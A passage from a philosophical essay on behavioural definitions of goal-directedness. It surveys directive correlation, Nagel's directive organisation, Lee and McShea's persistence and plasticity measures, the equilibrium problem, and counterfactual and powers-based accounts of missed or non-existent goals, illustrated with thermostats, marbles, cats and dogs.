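Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) avoids this problem by requiring the system's response to vary along with its circumstances. Sommerhoff called the relation *directive correlation*. It involves an earlier event, a circumstance in the environment, a response that occurs at the same time as the circumstance, and a later outcome. The response and the circumstance are directively correlated with respect to the outcome if:

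1. had the earlier event been different, within some range, both the circumstance and the response would have been different;
2. each of these responses would have matched its circumstance, so that together they led to the outcome;
3. mismatched pairs would not have led to it.

For the room with the thermostat, the earlier event could be a cold front arriving in the morning. The circumstance is the outside temperature at noon, the response is the heater's output at noon, and the outcome is a room at 20 °C in the afternoon. Matching pairs satisfy h = 0.1 × (20 − w), such as 2 kilowatts at 0 °C or 1.5 kilowatts at 5 °C. A mismatched pair, such as 1.5 kilowatts at 10 °C, would leave the room at 25 °C. The cave fails the test because nothing in it responds to the weather, and the fixed heater fails because its output never changes.

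On a day when it is 10 °C outside, both heaters give out 1 kilowatt and both rooms are at 20 °C. That day's records don't distinguish the heaters, but Sommerhoff's counterfactual definition does, because it depends on what they would have done in other weather.

Nagel's definition describes the system in more detail. It starts with a system S and a state G that S is in or could be in. A variable represents the state of each part of S on which G depends, and another represents the environment if that matters too. When S is in G, a *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take S out of G if the other variables stayed the same. S is *directively organised* towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, other variables change to compensate for it, so that S is later in G or at least tending towards it.

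If the outside temperature falls from 10 to 4 °C while the heater stays at 1 kilowatt, the room will settle at 14 °C, so the fall is a primary variation. The thermostat compensates by raising the heater's output to 1.6 kilowatts, which brings the room back to 20 °C. In Nagel's example of water in the blood, the kidneys can compensate by removing more or less water, and the muscles by releasing more or less.

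None of these definitions refers to wanting or trying. They are less helpful when the system can no longer compensate. At −10 °C, the room with the thermostat is neither at 20 °C nor approaching it. Whether it still has that goal is an instance of the wider problem of goal failure.

### Degrees

It would be arbitrary to require a system to compensate for any particular number of disturbances, so Braithwaite and Nagel, like Rosenblueth and Wiener, treat plasticity and persistence as matters of degree. For Nagel, the degree depends on the range of primary variations for which the system can compensate. The room with the thermostat can compensate for outside temperatures across a 20-degree range. A 3-kilowatt heater would extend this range down to −10 °C, and an air conditioner would extend it upwards.

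Oddly, this means we can make a room more goal-directed by buying a bigger heater, without changing how the thermostat controls it. That is reasonable if the degree measures how much it takes to defeat the system. It is less reasonable if the degree measures how definitely the system has the goal, since a weak animal can be just as intent on food as a strong one. There is also no common unit for comparing a range of outside temperatures with the distance whales can draw a torpedo off course. If one system copes with everything that defeats another and more besides, we can say it has the higher degree, but in many other cases there may be no answer.

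Counting conditions doesn't help, because we can get as many as we like by describing them more finely. Kodaj discusses a version of this objection that the philosopher Andrew Woodfield published in 1976. In the example, a defective rat finds the food from only one starting state, but if we move one molecule, we have a second starting state from which it also finds the food. Kodaj replies that we should describe the start and the end at the same level of detail.

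Comparing the variation at the start with the variation at the end is more informative than counting the conditions in which a system succeeds, as the heated rooms show. If we describe the outcome loosely, as a temperature between 10 and 30 °C, the fixed heater produces it whenever the outside temperature is between 0 and 20 °C, the same range over which the thermostat holds the room at exactly 20 °C. But over that range, the inside temperature varies by 20 degrees with the fixed heater and not at all with the thermostat.

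### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea propose a way to measure the two features in anything that moves towards a goal. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the thing closer to the goal and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. On an open line, R is one half. If 60 moves out of 100 are in the right direction, persistence is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.2. Near an edge the value of R is different, because some moves are impossible.

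Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how much longer the path to the goal becomes as the starting distance increases. If S is the slope of the line that best fits this relationship, plasticity is 1/S. Something that always goes straight to the goal scores 1, because each extra centimetre of distance adds a centimetre to the path. This measure departs from the traditional definition, which is based on reaching the goal from many starting points. That definition doesn't distinguish goal-directed movement from random movement, because something that wanders at random along a line or across a plane will eventually reach any given point, as long as no boundary or repelling force prevents it.

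Lee and McShea tried out the measures on bacteria and a man. The bacteria, *E. coli*, swam in a narrow channel with more of an attractive chemical at one end, and Lee and McShea used recordings of their positions taken every half-second. In a typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were towards the higher concentration. This is about 52 per cent, which gives a persistence of only 0.045. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the line that counted as the goal.

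The man had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. He did this 40 times, always starting from the centre. Within about 10 centimetres of the source, roughly where he began to feel the heat, his persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Further away it was mostly between 0.09 and 0.26. His plasticity was only 0.18.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the man had the reverse. They warn against using the figures to compare bacteria with people, because the tasks were so different. The plasticity scores also depend on the method. Lee and McShea measured the man's starting distance in a straight line, although his finger could move only along the grid, so even a perfect searcher would often have scored less than 1. They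 counted only the bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them, which left out many that started far away and wandered. They saw no reason to think this biased the slope, but it could easily have made the bacteria look more direct than they were.

The man's persistence score was above zero even where he could not feel the heat, because he avoided the edges of the plate and moved into areas he had not explored. Lee and McShea treat this as a distortion that they could in principle correct. But the man was trying to find the source the whole time, and searching systematically was a sensible way to do that. The corrected score would measure how well the heat guided him rather than whether finding the source was his goal.

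Lee and McShea treat a change of temperature as a kind of movement, so their measures can apply to the heated rooms. But they assume stable surroundings. If it is always 10 °C outside and the thermostat works smoothly, both rooms move directly towards 20 °C from any starting temperature, and both score 1 on each measure. Their scores would differ only if the trial were repeated in different weather. Lee and McShea also need to know where the goal is to count moves towards it, and they set no score above which something counts as goal-directed. They aim to compare systems that people already agree have goals, so the measures don't test whether a system has one.

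### The marble and the pendulum

The marble in the bowl and the pendulum, which always settle at their lowest points, seem both plastic and persistent. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

Kodaj denies that the marble is persistent, since barriers inside the bowl, like the walls of a maze, would trap it, whereas the rat would find its way round them. But a high enough wall would stop the rat too, and a blown fuse would stop the thermostat. The barriers show that the marble copes with fewer kinds of disturbance than the rat does, not that it copes with none.

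### Accepting a low degree

Perhaps we should accept that the marble has a goal to a very slight degree. Tugby is sympathetic to this option, and notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to count even a magnetic compass. The marble returns to the bottom only while it is in the bowl, and stays put if we place it on the floor, whereas a homing missile can cope with far more changes in its circumstances. An advantage of this reply is that it keeps the criterion behavioural, since it adds no condition about what is inside the system.

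But the degree may not be slight. A boulder in a wide valley could return to the bottom from a kilometre away. If we filled the bowl with syrup, the marble would slide down without overshooting. Every move would take it closer to the bottom, and its path would be exactly as long as its starting distance, so it would score perfectly on both of Lee and McShea's measures, far ahead of the bacteria and the man.

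A defender could argue that the marble compensates for only one kind of disturbance, a change in its position. If we tilt the bowl, the marble will settle away from its old resting place. Similarly, the room with the fixed heater recovers from a draught but not from a change in the weather. However, we could redescribe the marble's goal as the lowest point, wherever that is, and tilting the bowl would no longer stop the marble from reaching it. We could describe any system that settles into an equilibrium in this way. The defender needs a reason to reject such descriptions, as well as an answer to Nagel's worry that almost everything would have a goal.

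### Requiring independent variables

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent. At any moment, and within certain limits, each must be able to have any value whatever the values of the others. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and spread outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms, because no known law of nature links them. A pendulum does not meet the requirement, because the force pulling the bob back always depends on the bob's angle. For a bob of mass m at an angle θ from the vertical, that force is mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

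The condition also rules out the room with the fixed heater, which would otherwise meet Nagel's definition for the state of being ten degrees warmer than the outside. Suppose the outside temperature falls from 10 to 4 °C. If the room stayed at 20 °C, it would be 16 degrees warmer than the outside, so the fall is a primary variation. But the room now loses heat faster than the heater supplies it, and it cools until the difference is ten degrees again. The heat loss compensates for the fall, but it is not independent, because the temperature difference determines it. In the room with the thermostat, the heater's output is independent, because someone could cut the wire between the thermostat and the heater and then run the heater at any output, whatever the room's temperature.

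It is less clear which variables must be independent, and Bedau considers several possibilities. If any two variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band meets the condition, because local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet meets it too. If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so does the system that controls water in the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles respond separately to the concentration of water. If the disturbance must be independent of the restoring force, most genuine cases fail, because they work by matching the restoring force to the disturbance.

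Nagel's later version makes an exception for this matching. The disturbing and restoring variables must be independent except for the connection that the system itself creates, as the governor does. Bedau replies that a bowl also creates a connection, because the marble will no longer roll back if someone smashes the bowl. A defender of Nagel could answer that smashing the bowl removes the restoring force, whereas disconnecting the governor leaves both the engine and the arms free to move. That difference is real, but it depends on treating the governor as part of the system and the bowl's shape as a mere circumstance.

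Bedau also considers requiring that the causal link between disturbance and correction be complicated and indirect. But a pendulum could meet this requirement and still have no goal. His examples grow more elaborate and include a pendulum that hangs from a balloon on a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Another difficulty is that Nagel's condition refers to the known laws of nature. Suppes says that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. But the discovery of a new law could then change our verdict on whether a system has a goal, even though the system had not changed. Nagel had already come close to saying so in 1961, in a passage that Suppes quotes. He noted that people once regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, and he thought it an open question whether the distinction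 between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

This reply already depends partly on what is inside the system. An observer who sees an engine return to its normal speed after a change of load cannot tell whether the relevant variables are independent. She has to find the governor and disconnect it, or know enough about the engine to work out what would happen if she did. Some tests don't require opening the system. For example, holding an ice pack against the thermostat will turn on the heater in a warm room, which shows that no law ties the heater's output to the room's temperature. But she still has to identify the thermostat as a separate part. The philosopher Justin Garson, whom Tugby cites, describes the change as a turn towards mechanism. It brings in parts and their connections, though not beliefs or internal representations.

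### Requiring negative feedback

We could instead require a goal-directed system to have negative feedback. For example, the temperature of a room affects the thermostat, which in turn affects the room's temperature. Tugby thinks this condition and Nagel's support each other, because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent.

Whether the condition excludes the marble depends on what we mean by feedback. If feedback only requires that the distance from a target state controls a change that reduces that distance, the marble has it too, because the further it is up the side of a round bowl, the more strongly it accelerates back down. To exclude the marble, we have to require something more, such as a sensor that detects the distance and sends a signal to another part. Tugby describes feedback systems in roughly this way. But sensors and signals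 are part of how a system is built internally, so applying this condition requires knowing more about the system's insides than applying Nagel's, which leaves open how the parts affect one another.

The condition may also exclude too much. It is hard to apply to the pursuit of things that don't exist, since no signal can come back from them. It also excludes a heating controller that measures only the outside temperature, w. If the controller sets the heater to 0.1 × (20 − w) kilowatts, it will hold the room at 20 °C over exactly the same range of weather as the thermostat, and it satisfies Sommerhoff's definition. Yet there is no feedback, because the room temperature has no effect on the heater.

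An observer can tell this controller from the thermostat without looking inside either one, by choosing a different disturbance. Suppose it is 10 °C outside and someone opens a window, so the room now loses 0.15 kilowatts per degree. The thermostat raises the heater's output to 1.5 kilowatts and keeps the room at 20 °C. The other controller leaves the output at 1 kilowatt, and the room cools to about 16.7 °C. Feedback affects behaviour by letting a system compensate for disturbances its designer never considered. If that is why feedback matters, we can test directly for compensation across a wider range of disturbances and treat feedback as one way of achieving it.

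### Requiring a benefit

Bedau thinks pendulums lack value, and that making them more complicated would never give them any. He thinks a system has a goal only if its behaviour is good for something, or at least if a suitable person believed or intended that it would be. He offers this as a necessary condition, not a full definition. Something is good for a thing if it promotes interests the thing has in its own right. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off, but the water flowing into a whirlpool in a draining bath is not good for the whirlpool, even though the whirlpool would disappear without it.

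He supports it with two imaginary cases. An animal might have an organ of balance that works like a marble in a bowl, and a person might put a marble in a bowl on a table to find out how steady the table is. In both cases the marble moves as it did before, but Bedau argues that it can now be described in terms of purposes, at least partly because it benefits the animal or the person.

These cases are weaker than they look. The marble in the organ has acquired a function, but the goal of staying upright belongs to the animal. Bedau describes the organ as part of a goal-directed system. He anticipates the objection that the larger system, not the benefit, makes the difference, and answers that a solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. But a solar system has no goal to which its parts could contribute, so the example does not rule out that the marble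 matters because it contributes to the goal of something that already has one.

In a related definition by Bedau, something happens in order to produce a result only if it happens because it contributes to that result and the result is good. Kodaj objects with the example of Steve, who decides for no particular reason to count the blades of grass in his garden. Steve clearly has a goal, although the result is neither good nor bad. The example also counts against the weaker condition about belief and intention, if Steve can set himself the task without thinking that anyone will benefit from it.

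The value condition also distinguishes between systems that behave identically. A marble in an animal's organ of balance and a marble in a kitchen bowl would move the same way in every experiment. If Bedau is right, a behavioural test alone can never establish that a system has a goal. Before attributing a goal to an unfamiliar object, we would also have to find out whether its behaviour benefits anything, or whether anyone ever meant it to.

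## Goals that are missed or do not exist

Definitions based on plasticity and persistence mostly describe success. According to Tugby, the philosopher Lowell Nissen called such theories "trial and success" theories and complained that they leave out the large amount of behaviour directed at goals that are never reached.

These theories can account for an occasional failure because, as Scheffler pointed out, they attribute goals based on how similar behaviour turned out in the past. A falcon that misses a vole today belongs to a kind of animal that often catches them. The theories have trouble with goals that systems of a given kind rarely or never reach. Past successes can also mislead. A dog that has often got out of a room by scratching at the door may today be scratching to get at a smear of gravy.

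### A dog, a chemist and a cat

Scheffler's example of a missed goal is a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. We would naturally say it is trying to get out. If nobody ever opens the door, the dog never leaves, although it easily could if someone did.

In other cases the thing aimed at does not exist. Tugby mentions scientists who search for a certain element without hope of success. It is hard to see how their search could be plastic, because there are no alternative routes to something that isn't there.

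Scheffler also imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. We assume that it is waiting for a mouse, but the crouching would also fit a cat hoping for a bird or a bowl of cream. If the cat had reached its goal, we would know what the goal was. If no mouse lives behind the wall, the cat cannot reach its goal because the goal does not exist.

### Requiring success or dropping it

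If we define goals by behaviour and require the system to reach the outcome, the dog, the scientists and the cat never had the goals we attribute to them. Scheffler noted that Braithwaite could drop this requirement. But catching a mouse would have identified mice as the cat's goal. Without a catch, the behaviour of a cat that crouches for an hour and then walks away is consistent with indefinitely many goals. Scheffler called this "the difficulty of multiple goals". It is a form of underdetermination, and researchers have since proved mathematical results about underdetermination.

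The cat may have one particular goal that we cannot identify, or there may be no fact about which goal it has. If its goal is a state inside its head, there is a fact whether or not we can discover it, just as a coin under a cup is heads or tails whether or not anyone looks. But if a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits mice and cream equally well, nothing makes one of them the goal rather than the other. Tugby therefore considers underdetermination a metaphysical problem for behavioural theories, as well as a problem about what we can know. He thinks that, intuitively, there should be a definite answer about which goal the cat has.

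That intuition is strong for the dog in the cave but weaker for a crying newborn, who may be uncomfortable without seeking any particular remedy. A theory that left some goals vague might be right about newborns, but it would be much less plausible if it left open whether a cat at a mousehole was after a mouse or a bird.

The answer also depends on which behaviour we count as part of the pattern. A cat hunting mice and a cat hunting birds may both crouch for an hour, even though they would behave differently in other circumstances. If we include what the cat would do in those circumstances, there can be a fact about its goal even if nobody has done the experiment to discover it. There would be no fact only if the two goals led to the same behaviour in every possible circumstance.

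### What the cat would do

Woodfield observed in 1976 that theorists of this kind should define goals by what a system would do, rather than by what it does. For example, the dog would have left if someone had opened the cave. Tugby applies the same idea to the cat, whose crouching has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if the cat would persistently chase and catch any mouse that came out. Catching, unlike wanting or aiming, can be described as a sequence of causes and effects. The definition also covers a cat that waits all night when no mouse comes out.

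This definition is too strict, however. Cats often miss, and if this mouse would have escaped, the definition implies that the cat was not hunting it. Failure is again impossible, although the success required is now hypothetical. We could require only that the cat would pursue the mouse, but to pursue something is to follow it in order to catch it, which already involves a purpose. A better requirement is that the cat would move in whichever direction brought it closer to the mouse. Nagel's definition already allowed for this, since a system could meet it by tending towards its goal.

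### When the test removes the goal

Tugby points out that philosophers have had much the same argument about dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile, just as a dog that never escapes still has the goal of escaping. The obvious definition of fragility is also a counterfactual: the glass would break if something struck it.

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample to definitions of this form. We might define a live wire as one from which current would flow into any conductor that touched it. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that switches off the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, yet no current would flow if anything touched it.

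Tugby describes a similar case in which the cat's owner would bring the cat some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat likes salmon much more than mice, so it would abandon the mouse. The counterfactual is false, but the cat was still waiting for a mouse. Nissen had used examples with this structure against Nagel in 1981. One of his characters has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock, and another has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would quickly pull a muscle.

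The dog in the cave can also lose its goal during the test. Tugby supposes that it is freezing outside. If someone opened the door, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay, and we would wrongly conclude that staying had been its goal all along.

An experimenter could avoid the problem with the cat by keeping the owner out of the room. Separating the cold from the test is harder, because opening the door exposes the dog to the cold, so the experimenter would have to wait for a mild day. In both cases she would rely on conditions that the simple counterfactual does not include.

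The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair for dispositions in 1997. An electro-fink works by changing the wire, so Lewis required the object to keep the internal property responsible for its disposition for long enough to produce the effect. Following Tugby's adaptation, we can apply this to the cat in four steps:

1. Take the psychological and physical properties that underlie the cat's crouching at a time *t*.
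2. Suppose that a mouse appears at *t*.
3. Suppose also that the cat keeps those properties until a later time *t′*.
4. The crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would then catch it, by persistent means.

We can ignore what would happen if the owner brought the salmon, because the salmon changes the cat's psychological state. We can ignore the cold air and the pulled muscle for the same reason.

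Tugby does not say which properties the cat has to keep. Seeing a mouse changes a cat's brain, so if everything inside the cat had to stay the same, it would go on crouching while the mouse walked past. If the cat has to keep only whatever makes it a mouse hunter, we need to know what that is, which is close to what we wanted the definition to tell us.

An observer also cannot hold a cat's brain state fixed, so the repaired definition is no longer a purely behavioural criterion. Some of its defenders may accept this. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, remarked that Taylor and Scheffler objected mainly to "black box" assumptions and the word "teleological", while both sides largely accepted the concept of feedback. Someone willing to look at mechanisms can give up the black box and still avoid assuming beliefs and desires.

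### Outside interference

Lewis's condition does not help when something outside a system prevents the outcome without changing the system. In 1998, the philosopher Alexander Bird gave the example of a uranium pile. Above a critical mass, the pile is disposed to undergo a devastating chain reaction. Boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, apparently without altering the uranium's intrinsic properties. Philosophers call this kind of interference an *antidote*.

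Tugby describes a bird of prey whose victims regularly cast unusual shadows that disorientate it. The bird has the goal of killing them and all the internal properties it needs for hunting, but it would still miss. Heat-seeking missiles would be in the same position if every aircraft released flares.

### Imitation of another goal

Sometimes a system would bring about an outcome that is not its goal. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that is not fragile, but if someone struck it, the noise would annoy a person nearby so much that he would rip the dish apart. A simple counterfactual definition would wrongly count the dish as fragile because it would break if struck.

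Douglas Ehring had published a similar example about goals in 1984. A bird of prey systematically misses its target, so it generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. Its goal is to kill, but both its actual behaviour and what it would do on other occasions suggest that its goal is to wound.

This example is less damaging than it looks, because Ehring stipulates the bird's goal. If the goal is to kill, we would expect some sign of it. The bird might strike again whenever a wounded animal moved, and stop once the animal was dead. A wider set of counterfactuals would then identify the right goal, and the example would refute only definitions that use too few of them.

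But suppose the bird would leave its prey wounded in every possible circumstance, even when killing it would be easy. Someone who thinks that goals consist in behaviour could reasonably deny that this bird has the goal of killing. Anyone who insists that it does is assuming that something besides behaviour determines the goal, which is what the two sides disagree about.

We might also detect the bird's failure from a mismatch between its strike and its other behaviour. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, hold that failure shows up as a lack of coordination among an organism's goals and its sensorimotor schemes (patterns of perceiving and moving). They give the well-known example of a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place and still reaches there after watching someone hide it in another. Ehring's bird would show a similar mismatch if it struck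 and then began the movements it uses to eat dead prey while its victim was running away.

Scheffler's bowl of cream is a more serious problem. If someone put a bowl within reach, the cat would go for it, so the simple counterfactual implies that the crouching is directed at cream. Tugby regards this as another case of imitation. Requiring persistence doesn't help, because the cat might well follow the bowl if someone dragged it across the floor.

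However, the cat would also go for the cream if it were lying on the sofa instead of crouching by the mouse hole. The counterfactual is about what would tempt the cat next, not what its crouching is directed at. The crouching has a special connection with mice if the cat would not be crouching there without the hole or the smell of mice. We can therefore distinguish mice from cream as the goal by asking what the behaviour depends on, as well as what it would lead to.

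### "If there had been no obstacles"

Woodfield, who did not hold the behavioural theory, considered adding a more general condition, that the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if there had been no obstacles. The absence of something essential would also count as an obstacle. This condition would cover the shadows, the flares and the missing mouse.

An obstacle is difficult to define. We cannot list everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse, because the list has no end. If we define an obstacle as whatever would prevent the outcome, then, as Tugby objects, the condition becomes trivial, because it means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome. By this definition, a stone rolling down a hill had both the goal of blocking the drain and the goal of reaching the sea, since it would have done either if nothing had prevented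 it.

Saying that the dog would leave in "ideal" conditions is no better. As Tugby argues, we already need some idea of the dog's goal to decide which conditions are ideal. Freezing air might be ideal for a dog that wants to cool down, but not for one that wants a walk. We could instead say that the dog would leave if its goal did not change, but then the definition of a goal would contain the word "goal".

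### Searching for what does not exist

If we set aside the difficulty of defining obstacles, Woodfield's condition treats a goal that does not exist like one that the system fails to reach. This works when the goal could have existed. A light-seeking machine in a dark room has no light to seek, but it would head for a lamp if someone switched one on.

Theories that require negative feedback seem to exclude behaviour directed at missing goals, an objection that Tugby credits to Nissen and Garson. The 1943 paper is open to this objection because Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. If the feedback had to come from the goal, the search for a non-existent element would not be purposeful. But they also wrote that signals from the goal are necessary at some time "if a goal is to be attained". Taken literally, this makes the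 signals necessary only for reaching a goal, which that search will never do.

Feedback can, however, come from something other than the thing sought. A thermostat set to 40 °C in a house with a weak heater may never encounter air at that temperature, but it still measures the air around it and keeps the heater on. Similarly, a chemist looking for an unknown element might test a sample, find that it lacks the expected properties and move on to the next. Her results control her behaviour even if no sample will ever pass. Another reply is that the feedback comes from an internal representation of the target.

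Counterfactuals raise a further problem when the goal is impossible. Suppose the chemist is looking for an element between hydrogen and helium. No such element could exist, because a hydrogen atom has one proton and a helium atom has two. On the standard logical treatment, a counterfactual with an impossible condition is automatically true. It is then true that the chemist would find the element if it existed, but also that she would throw it away and that a rolling stone would find it. The simple counterfactual would therefore attribute every impossible goal to every system.

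We could still learn about the chemist's goal by asking what she would do in situations that can occur. A colleague could plant a sample doctored to give the expected readings. If she then stopped searching and announced a discovery, this would be evidence that she had been looking for the element, but it would also fit the goal of finding any sample that gave those readings. The colleague could test which goal she had by confessing. If she cared only about the readings, she would have no reason to start searching again.

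### Success in enough cases

In 2008 the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that an object has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. This account does not require a list of obstacles. Tugby considers it one of the more promising recent proposals.

In the cat example, we could imagine a mouse appearing in many circumstances and ask how often the cat would catch it. If the owner would bring salmon in only 3 of 100 cases, the salmon would make little difference to the result. A few strange cases would no longer refute the claim that the cat was hunting mice.

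But what proportion is suitable? Most acorns never become oak trees, and Ehring's bird may hardly ever kill anything. If we set the threshold low enough to include them, we may also have to include the stone, since stones occasionally block drains. If we choose a different threshold for each system to fit the goals we already think it has, we learn nothing. Tugby notes that Barbara Vetter, a philosopher who works on dispositions, has also raised a worry about triviality here.

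We could instead compare how often the outcome occurs with how often it would occur if the system did not respond to its circumstances. Lee and McShea similarly corrected for moves that would go towards the goal by chance. A cat that watches the hole will catch more mice than one that sleeps beside it. For the stone, the two rates are the same, because it does not adjust its path to the position of the drain. But if Ehring's bird never killed anything, the comparison would not show that it was trying to.

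### Conditions that suit the species

Biology might provide a less arbitrary way to choose the relevant circumstances. Stovall (2024), in *The teleological modal profile and subjunctive background of organic generation and growth*, argues that organisms develop and grow robustly under a variety of influences characteristic of their species, meaning that the process would still take its course if those influences were different. Stovall sets out these counterfactual conditions in a two-dimensional array, which partly accounts for what is purposive about ferns, cacti, cheetahs and gazelles.

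Defining the conditions by species is more informative than calling them "ideal". For example, a month without rain is normal for many cacti but could kill a fern. We can therefore treat the drought as unusual for the fern without first asking what its goal is. This works as long as biologists can establish which influences are characteristic of a species without assuming what its goals are.

It is less helpful for a machine that is the only one of its kind, or for an animal doing something unusual for its species. Also, Stovall is mainly interested in what it means to describe organisms as purposive. Someone could know what it means to say that a cheetah is hunting and still be unable to tell whether a particular cheetah is hunting or just running.

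### Goals as powers

Tugby suspects that all these repairs get the order of explanation between goals and counterfactuals backwards. We could say that the dog has the goal of leaving because it would leave if the door opened, or that it would leave because it has that goal. Anyone who defines goals by counterfactuals has to give the first answer, but the second seems more natural. It also explains why the counterfactual is true, since something about the dog or its surroundings must determine what it would do.

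Tugby explores the alternative that goals depend on *powers*, without claiming to have proved that a counterfactual definition is impossible. A power is a real property directed at a particular result, whether or not it ever produces that result. Salt has the power to dissolve even if it never gets wet. On this view, a goal-directed system has a more complex power that is plastic and persistent.

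Counterfactuals are then evidence that a system has a goal, but they do not constitute having it. This answers several of the counterexamples. The cat has the relevant power until the salmon arrives and changes what the cat wants. The shadows prevent the bird from exercising its power but do not remove it. A dog that never gets out of the cave can still have the relevant power, just as salt that never dissolves is still soluble.

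George Molnar, an early defender of powers, compared the way a power is directed at something with the way a thought is directed at its object. In both cases, the object need not exist. Tugby doubts this comparison because electrons have powers but it is hard to see how they could represent anything, and because thinking about something is different from striving for it. Bird treats the directedness as a relation between properties. Tugby is more optimistic about the view of Nick Kroll, who identifies a disposition with a state of being directed at an end and does not try to explain this directedness in simpler terms.

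This account allows for failure but leaves directedness unexplained. That may be right if no explanation exists, but it will not satisfy anyone who hoped to define goals in non-purposive terms. The account also will not persuade those who reject powers and think the laws of nature determine what things can do.

We can't identify what the cat is waiting for from its powers, either. A cat has the power to catch mice and to find cream even when it is asleep. To say that its crouching is directed at a mouse, we have to say that its power to catch mice is the active one. Kroll's theory allows for this, because it holds that activating a disposition can start a process directed at its end. But an observer still has to find out which power is active, and her evidence will be the same counterfactuals as before.

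Tugby acknowledges two further difficulties. If a power needs only a little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, then most or even all powers might count, perhaps including the power of salt to dissolve. It is also unclear whether the theory can accommodate impossible goals. The chemist can look for an element between hydrogen and helium, but it would be strange to say she has the power to find it.

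### Testing without a definition

Philosophers have not agreed on a counterfactual definition of fragility, but anyone can test whether a glass is fragile by hitting it. Counterexamples to such definitions, like electro-finks and styrofoam haters, do not prevent that test, so salmon and shadows do not prevent us from testing for goals.

Circular reasoning is also less harmful in a test than in a definition. We might choose a mild day to open the cave because we suspect that the dog wants to leave but would change its mind in the cold. This choice relies on a guess about the dog's goal, but the result can still show that the guess was wrong. If the dog ignores the opening and keeps pawing at the door, we should check whether it is after something on the door, such as gravy.

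For Scheffler's cat, we might compare three hypotheses and expect something like the following results.

| Change | Waiting for a mouse | Waiting for cream | Resting in a quiet corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse runs out | Chases it | May chase it | May chase it |
| Someone puts down a bowl of cream | May go to it | Goes to it | May go to it |
| The smell of mice moves to another hole | Moves to the other hole | Stays | Stays |
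| The person who usually brings cream goes out | Stays | Leaves | Stays |

Releasing a mouse is a poor test, even though it is the change described in the simple counterfactual, because a cat that was only resting might chase it too. Moving the smell separates the hypotheses better. Any of these tests could still go wrong. For example, a cat that was hunting mice might stay at the old hole because its nose is blocked. But the experimenter can check whether the cat responds to other smells, and she only has to rule out interference that she has reason to suspect.

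Biologists can also study goals without a complete definition. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) accept that the concept of goal-directedness remains philosophically problematic, and describe goal-directed activities as a basis for investigating the mechanisms behind them. They concentrate on survival goals, such as supplying the body's tissues with adequate nutrition. One feature they emphasise is normativity, which allows us to say that an activity has gone right or wrong.

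Some questions need a definition. We already know how a pendulum would behave, so no experiment can settle whether its slight plasticity is enough for it to have a goal. More tests also cannot distinguish between two goals that would produce the same behaviour in every circumstance.

Even a well-chosen series of tests works only if the system keeps the same goal from one trial to the next. A dog may learn from the first trial that pawing at the door brings someone to open it, and then paw at the door the next day because it wants company.

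## Behaviour that occurs because it tends to bring about an end

If a dog paws at a door and both opens it and gets gravy on its paw, we cannot tell from the results which was the goal. We might do better to ask why the dog is pawing. Perry had already required that a goal help explain the behaviour, and in the 1960s and 1970s the philosophers Charles Taylor and Larry Wright based definitions on a similar idea.

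### From "required" to "tends"

Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor, who attacked the cyberneticians) published *The Explanation of Behaviour* in 1964. His definition concerns a goal G, a behaviour B and the situation S just before it. Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, quotes the central clause, that B occurs because "S was such that it required B for G to come about".

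Suppose a cat is outside a house and the only way in is through a flap. If the cat pushes the flap because getting in requires it, the cat has the goal of getting in. This explanation refers to the layout of the house, which is in place before the cat moves. The explanation would still hold if someone grabbed the cat halfway through the flap.

Charles Taylor regarded teleological explanations as causal and open to ordinary testing. They differ from mechanistic explanations in that they refer to a goal. He contrasted teleological laws, which single out one result, with Newton's principle of inertia, which does not single out any direction of motion.

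The word "required" is a problem because there is usually more than one way to reach a goal. If the house has two flaps, neither one is required for getting in. Charles Taylor allowed a weaker kind of explanation, in which the goal only partly explains the behaviour because other actions would also have achieved it. In the stronger kind, we describe the goal narrowly enough to include the route. Ayers illustrates this with a basket containing an apple, an orange and a banana. The goal of getting something to eat only partly explains why someone takes the banana. If he has agreed not to eat any more apples or oranges, the goal of getting a banana explains it better.

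Narrowing the goal to fit the route is risky, though. The cat's goal becomes getting in by the left-hand flap, and if we keep narrowing it, the goal becomes doing exactly what the cat did, which doesn't explain why the cat did it.

Wright's version of 1972 avoids this problem. A system does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G;
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

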